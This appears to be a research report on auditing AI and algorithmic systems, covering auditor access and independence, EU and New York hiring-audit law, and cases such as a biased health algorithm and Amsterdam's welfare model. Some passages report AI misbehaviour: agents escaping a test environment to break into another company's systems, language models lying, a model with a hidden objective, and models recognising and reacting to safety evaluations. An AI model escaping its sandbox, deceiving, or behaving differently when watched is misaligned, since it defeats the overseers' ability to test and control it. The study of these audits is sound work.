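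BAFA reduces the number of queries but not necessarily the total cost, because retraining the small models takes considerable computing power. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. The range is also less dependable when the small models differ greatly from the product. In the hate speech test, it contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini.

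### What access, data and compute each add

Auditors rarely get everything they ask for, so it helps to know what to ask for first. To study this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a neural network, which they call a probe, to carry out an audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

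At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds numerical scores, and further levels add the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps in its calculation. The researchers trained probes at every combination of access, data and compute, ran each combination 64 times, and looked for combinations that worked equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries.

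| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data | Data and compute |
| Detect answers that really belong to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers trained on synthetic data | Access |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

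In the fairness task, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

The result for data probably applies widely, but the exact figures may not. Each classifier had only five inputs, whereas a résumé screener reads whole documents. The study's design may also explain part of the benefit of compute, because the probe, a neural network, had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap that an auditor can calculate by subtracting one average from another.

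By contrast, when the probe was given only final answers, its AUC for detecting manipulated answers stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped little beyond about 100.

Black-box access can therefore be enough to measure a gap, but only if the auditor has some other reason to trust the answers, such as having collected them through ordinary customer accounts that the company couldn't identify as the auditor's.

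In the lie detection task, access to one hidden layer raised the probe's AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. But even with full access and all the data, its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from its training data. In some cases, more data or access made it worse on these new lies, perhaps because it had overfit to the lies it was trained on.

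### Trade secrets, privacy and deeper access

Companies have real reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. Goyal and colleagues note that even with only API access, people can work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or train a competing model on its answers. Internal access exposes more, including personal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

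Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators and preventing evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

Auditors reply that they can't answer every question from a model's outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Secrecy can also limit what the auditor reports. A person who knew of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

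Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse access for an ordinary bias audit, because an auditor who compares selection rates needs many outputs and each person's group, but not the model's weights. Privacy concerns are harder to address, because the auditor has to link people's race or sex to what happened to them. A company can reduce the risk by removing names, or by letting the auditor analyse the records on the company's servers and take away only the totals. The argument for internal access is much stronger if the auditor suspects that the company has altered the answers, since more queries may not reveal the changes.

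### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

An auditor is independent to the extent that the auditee can't influence the findings. Payment gives the auditee influence, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The power to choose the auditor has a similar effect. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes how ambiguous rules leave decisions to the auditor's discretion. Companies then have an incentive to choose an auditor whose standards are easy to meet.

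Aviation certification requires independent outside auditors, but Davis and colleagues note that practices labelled AI audits often lack independent oversight. New York City sets independence rules for its hiring audits.

The terms of recent agreements between AI developers and safety evaluators can vary widely. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

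In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they evaluate and to hold no equity in them.

Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly supported editorial independence. It added that the talks had changed quickly. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

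The exact wording of an editing clause affects how much a company can remove. OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public was much broader than pymetrics's right to remove confidential information, because nearly everything an investigator sees inside a company is non-public.

Government evaluators can face similar limits. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In the United States, officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to pause public reports on its model reviews while it implemented an executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

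Affiliations, as well as money, can raise doubts about an auditor's independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Publishing the evidence would make the auditor's loyalties matter less, because readers could check the results, for example by recalculating impact ratios from a table of selection rates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Evidence from many bias audits is easier to publish than evidence about the loss-of-control risks that Cotra discusses, because a table of selection rates reveals little about how a model works.

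### Favourable data and models that recognise tests

Even an independent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion from accurate numbers if someone else selects the evidence. An auditee might hand over only its best months or leave out the jobs with the largest gaps. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for a complete list of jobs and dates, drawing the sample themselves, and comparing the records with evidence from elsewhere, such as applicants' rejection letters.

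A test can also be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic looked for such an effect in its own audits, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. An AI judge concluded from evidence inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed or by how much.

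Neither figure comes from a bias test. Ordinary résumés submitted one at a time contain few signs of an audit. Prompts that show two nearly identical candidates side by side or describe an artificial dilemma contain more. The best precaution is to send realistic cases through the live product, then check whether the results resemble those in its logs.

### Audits by the people affected

Experts usually decide what an audit measures. In a participatory audit, the people a system affects set the standards and judge the system against them. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops at the end of 2025 in which 21 people examined a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia.

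Participants searched for "famous doctor", first with a ranker that matches keywords and then with a neural ranker that interprets meaning. The keyword ranker scored 0.09 on NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, and the neural ranker scored 1, the maximum. An expert who relied on that measure would have found nothing to improve in the neural ranker. The participants noticed who was missing, and one note read: "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European."

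Beyond the ranking, participants also asked where the articles came from and wanted a way to report harmful results. The researchers offered filters and an automatic fairness setting, but one participant felt filtering was like "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

However, the participants initially missed a fault that the researchers had planted. The researchers added keywords to a biography that normally ranked 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol, which moved it into the top five. Participants questioned the biography only after the facilitators had prompted them several times. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the neural ranker's earlier success had made people less critical.

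The workshops are good evidence of what users care about but weaker evidence that experts would miss it, because no expert auditors reviewed the same results. The participants were volunteers recruited on a university campus, most of them under 35, and the researchers did not specifically seek out people whom a search engine had harmed. For a résumé screener, the equivalent group would include rejected applicants, who might notice that the upload form garbles foreign qualifications before an expert thinks to test for it.

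## What laws and standards require, and what New York's hiring audits produced

When no law governs an audit, the auditor and the organization being audited decide what to measure, whose records to use and what to publish. A law can require a process, such as a yearly test for bias, or a result that the product has to reach. The main rules for AI products so far require processes. New York City has enforced one such rule for hiring software since 2023, long enough to show how employers and auditors have responded.

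### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies its main testing duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For a résumé screener, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the employer.

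Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the Act's current text, lists requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency to deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table covers the provisions most relevant to bias and reliability, including two on quality management and monitoring from elsewhere in the Act.

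| Provision | What the provider has to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 (data) | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and act against them | None |
| Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions, and make the system perform consistently and withstand errors and faults | None, but the provider declares a figure |
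| Article 17 (quality management) | Keep written procedures for testing the system before, during and after development | None |
| Article 72 (monitoring) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | None |

Article 10 requires a provider to look for bias but does not name a measure. The common measures conflict when base rates differ, so two vendors could reach opposite conclusions about the same screener if one compared selection rates and the other compared precision. Compliance with Article 15 is easier to check. If a vendor declares 90% accuracy, the assessor can test that figure, although nothing in the Act establishes that 90% is enough.

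Vendors will often assess their own products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that among the standalone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Vendors of hiring software check their own compliance, and national authorities can ask for the documents later. The amended Act also lets public bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain those documents through the authority that supervises the product.

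### Later dates and an exemption for older products

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as résumé screeners, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards should help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. Until the standards exist, vendors have little official guidance on what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

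If a vendor launches a screener before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the vendor can keep selling new copies to private employers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption makes integrity a legal question as well as a technical one. If a vendor replaces the language model inside an older screener without disclosing it, the design may have changed enough for the duties to apply, but a regulator would have to learn of the replacement before enforcing them.

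The amendment also softened two of the duties in the table. The original Act let only the smallest companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, and the amendment extends that option to all small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission will also publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans, instead of a binding one, by September 2027.

### Permission to use sensitive data

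European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as race, religion and health, which an auditor may need when comparing groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, so an employer can now use the data to check its own use of a screener for bias.

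The conditions are strict: the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Read literally, the ban on sharing could prevent an outside auditor from seeing individual records, so the auditor would have to rely on totals calculated by the company. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but the new permission for everyone else creates no such duty.

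### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish AI standards under the label ISO/IEC. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

| Standard | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for AI | A process that an outside body can certify |
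| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Guidance on where bias comes from and how to measure it |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias in machine learning | Techniques for reducing bias at each stage of development |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality of AI systems | A list of qualities, such as robustness, for which a company sets its own targets |

None of the four sets a general pass mark for bias or accuracy. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company systematically assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its results. A company could hold that certificate and still sell a screener with an impact ratio of 0.6.

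Regulators and standards bodies have good reasons to avoid a universal pass mark. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis tool needed very different cutoffs to catch the same share of cases, so no single cutoff would have suited them all. A vendor can also meet a target for selection rates by passing more unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. But without a pass mark, a bad result has no consequence unless someone with authority reviews it and acts.

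### American rules on hiring software

Illinois takes a different approach from the EU. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Employers may still want to test their software, since they can't otherwise know whether they are breaking the ban.

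Federal policy is moving away from statistical comparisons between groups. The Justice Department has issued an opinion against broad disparate impact liability, and the EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. New York City's audit requirement would remain in place if the guidelines were withdrawn, because it is a local law and does not depend on the four-fifths threshold.

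### Who has to comply with Local Law 144

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in New York City unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

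The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, a tool meets this test only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

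Suppose an employer gives a screener's score 40% of the weight in its final decision, and an interview and references 30% each. The law applies because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers references to 20%, the score still affects each applicant's total as much as before, but the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply because the score no longer outweighs the interview.

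Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. If an employer decides that its software does not, it publishes nothing, and job applicants cannot tell it apart from an employer that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but could not treat the absence of others as proof of violations.

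Companies helped narrow the law. *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites research on the public comments about the city's draft rules. That research found that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, pregnancy and age.

### What the annual audit contains

A covered employer must have had its tool audited by an independent auditor within the past year. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores people, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

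Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must state how many people they excluded because their sex or race was unknown. The employer publishes a summary on its website and tells applicants in New York that it uses the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative process. DLA Piper puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

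Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case. A different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law.

The median can also hide a disparity in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 24 men and 12 women do, the impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.5, and the audit would not show it. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, employers choose their own thresholds, so the median rarely matches the score below which they reject applicants.

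### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, whose lead researcher works at the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not meet the law's definition.

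At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Each audit contains many ratios, and some will be low by chance, so this does not mean that half the tools failed the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be, so the two results are compatible. Neither result shows how many of the low ratios reflect a real difference, which would take a significance test for each group.

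The low ratios all appeared when auditors compared applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other cases followed no clear pattern.

Auditors interpreted the rules for choosing the comparison group differently, so their calculations varied. An impact ratio should never be higher than 1, because the comparison group is the one selected most often, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. For two tools, one of which detects plagiarism, being "selected" was bad for the applicant, so a lower selection rate was better for a group.

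The reports also left out basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, and could not find the jobs concerned in 62%. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether the tool had changed between one year's audit and the next. An applicant reading such a report cannot be sure that the auditor examined the software now scoring applications.

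Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had an identifiable follow-up in 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but the law requires those still using it to have a new audit every year.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Several had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

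lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count the people known to belong to the group, and "unknown" counts everyone whose group is missing. The group's rate is lowest if all the unknown people belong to it and the tool rejected them all. It is highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing each rate by the most selected group's reported rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

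Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 90 of 200 in group B. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them belong to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (90 ÷ 300) to 63% (190 ÷ 300), and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. With only 26 unknown applicants, the lower limit would still fall below 0.8.

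The range depends heavily on what the auditor assumes. The table keeps group A's rate at 50% throughout.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for group B | Highest ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to group B, and nobody knows how they fared | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| They divide between the groups as the known applicants do, so about 29 belong to group B | 0.79 | 1.04 |
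| The tool selected 48 of them, but any of them could belong to group B | 0.71 | 1.11 |

Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. The audits can't rule out the 70% figure, but it is a poor estimate of how many tools are biased, because it is very unlikely that everyone who skipped the question about race belongs to one group and was rejected. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also doubt the second assumption, because people who withhold their race may differ from people who state it.

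The third row shows an easy improvement. The employer already knows how many applicants of unknown race its tool selected, and publishing that number would narrow the range without asking anyone for their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to publish it.

### Test data and pooled data

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead, but the law gives little guidance on where test data should come from. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The source was unclear in the rest.

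Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have no connection to race or sex, so such a test will find no bias beyond chance, however the real product behaves. In another case, the data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Audits based on historical data can hide adverse impact in individual positions. An auditor may pool records from many employers and many kinds of job, and an employer can use the resulting audit even if it contributed few or none of the records. The pymetrics study found adverse impact in dozens of individual positions but none in the pooled figures.

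Gerchick and colleagues found signs of pooling in reports posted by different companies. Audits of the vendor HireVue's tools, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to contain some identical results. The law permits pooling, and the researchers could not establish in every case why the results matched. But applicants often could not learn from a company's report how the tool treats people applying to that company.

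Companies made strong claims despite these limits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic information was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

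### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts Local Law 144 audits itself and carried out the HireVue audits with identical results.

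The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so half the companies did not necessarily break the law. But the city's review missed problems that another public body found. The city's reviewers had not used their formal workbook for these investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

The comparison also leaves out the employers most likely to be in violation, those that used a covered tool and published no audit. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and those lists included only employers that had published an audit.

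The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 information line, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have little reason to call, because if an employer illegally fails to tell them about the tool, they may never learn that software rejected them.

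The agency responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations would lack such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, check whether employers renew their audits, consult technical experts, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

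### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients that the law firm WilmerHale published in November, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The warning lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

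The proposed rules WilmerHale highlights concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

Tougher enforcement should produce more audits and fewer missing dates, but it can't fix weaknesses that the rules allow. An employer can comply fully while measuring rates at the median, using other companies' records, and leaving out most applicants because their race is unknown.

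### The case for requiring audits anyway

Supporters of the law argue that public records are valuable even without a pass mark. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the technology research institute Data & Society emphasises that employers have to account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of cities and states acting without comprehensive national legislation. On this view, a modest law produces evidence that legislators can use to write a better one.

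The published audits partly support this. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues would have had little to study. They could calculate the effect of missing data because auditors have to state how many people they excluded. The state's auditors then compared their own findings with the city's for companies that outside researchers had listed. Both the list and the comparison also relied on records the law created.

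But the records are too incomplete and short-lived to support the argument. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their copy of its data, so they dropped it. Some audits also used pooled or invented data, which weakens the claim that employers account for how they treat actual job seekers.

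The published audits may also be unrepresentative. An employer that expects a low impact ratio has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, because publishing the ratio could invite a lawsuit. The 116 audits therefore cannot show how common adverse impact is among New York employers.

The evidence for stronger duties now exists, but more than three years after enforcement began, the city has followed up with a study. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, that the agency keep every audit on a public website, and that each audit identify the tool's version. These changes would not require agreement on a pass mark. Registration would also help with null compliance, but only if employers had to register even tools they consider exempt.

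## Whether audit results track harm to people

An impact ratio describes how a product sorted a group of applicants, but not what happened to them afterwards. One rejected applicant may have found a better job the same week, while another may have spent months out of work. Auditors measure disparities and errors because they expect these to harm people, and for some products there is evidence on whether they do.

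### From an error to a harm

Most audits measure only a product's output, such as a fraud flag. Harm comes later, when someone decides what to do about the output and that decision affects a person, for example by delaying a payment. These effects accumulate across everyone the product processes.

Staff can change a disparity completely before it reaches anyone. For a benefits office that screens people for fraud, a rough formula is

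people wrongly investigated = people screened × share wrongly flagged × share of wrong flags that staff act on

Suppose the office screens 10,000 people from each of two groups, and its software wrongly flags 4% of group A and 2% of group B. An auditor would report that group A's error rate is twice as high. But if staff dismiss 75% of the wrong flags in group A and only 25% in group B, they wrongly investigate 100 people from group A and 150 from group B, which reverses the disparity. If the dismissal rates were swapped, they would wrongly investigate 300 people from group A and 50 from group B, which would make the disparity much worse.

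The same error also harms some people more than others. Someone without savings may lose their home over a delayed benefit payment that would only inconvenience someone with savings. Errors can accumulate for one person too, as with the applicants whom pymetrics' models rejected for every position they tried. Vadlamani and colleagues note that auditing such broad effects often means following a system over a long period, which a yearly check of selection rates does not do.

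### What would make a measure valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. To show that a "bias score" has construct validity, an auditor needs a definition of bias and evidence that the score responds to bias and not to something else, such as the length of a résumé. Different measures of the same thing should also agree, but the ten bias tests ranked the same models inconsistently.

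Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts a later outcome. Researchers could test the predictive validity of impact ratios by auditing 50 résumé screeners, following the people who apply through them, and checking whether the screeners with the lowest ratios lead to the largest gaps in job offers between equally qualified people from different demographic groups. This study would be hard to run because 50 vendors would have to cooperate and the researchers would have to find out how qualified the rejected applicants were.

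A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. The number of spelling mistakes in a vendor's manual might predict which products fail, because careless companies make mistakes in both manuals and products. But the count doesn't measure product failure, and a vendor could correct the spelling without improving the product.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known failure of construct validity in this field comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred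 those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help. The algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs. Cost data is easy to obtain from insurance records, and cost seems like a reasonable substitute for need. The predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients, so an auditor who used cost as the ground truth would have passed the algorithm.

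Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same algorithmic risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm used predicted spending to measure need, and the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore treated Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors who made the final decisions corrected only a small part of the disparity.

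The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias. But even this study didn't measure how much worse patients fared because they missed the programme.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose a measure much closer to the harm it worried about. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a task that caseworkers had done until then. During an investigation, officials may request bank records, summon people to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.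 More than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, none of them an explicit demographic trait such as gender or nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed it using totals that the city calculated from its own records. The original model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on a fourth:

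| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. To correct the model, it gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. In the next test, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

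The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed attention. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications.

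Lighthouse Reports could explain some of this. More than half the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the cutoff was probably too low. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain and may have been partly chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would give a z of about 1.4, which is not significant at the 5% level. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, z would be about 2.1, which is significant.

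It is also unclear how the model would have compared with caseworkers on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, making a comparison impossible. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application.

An earlier test had shown that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. When the city abandoned the model, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. This probably spared some people a pointless investigation, since the model was flagging too many, but it did not remove the disparity. An auditor who looks only at the software would miss this, because the harm a product causes depends on what would have happened to people without it.

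### The police face search

UK police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software gives each stored photo a similarity score and returns those above a match threshold, so this setting determines how many people the software exposes to suspicion. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (December 2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

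The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an independent test of the software, which Cognitec made. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. For some searches they left the volunteer's own photo out of the database, so any match in those searches was false.

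| Match threshold | Correct photo found | False match: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
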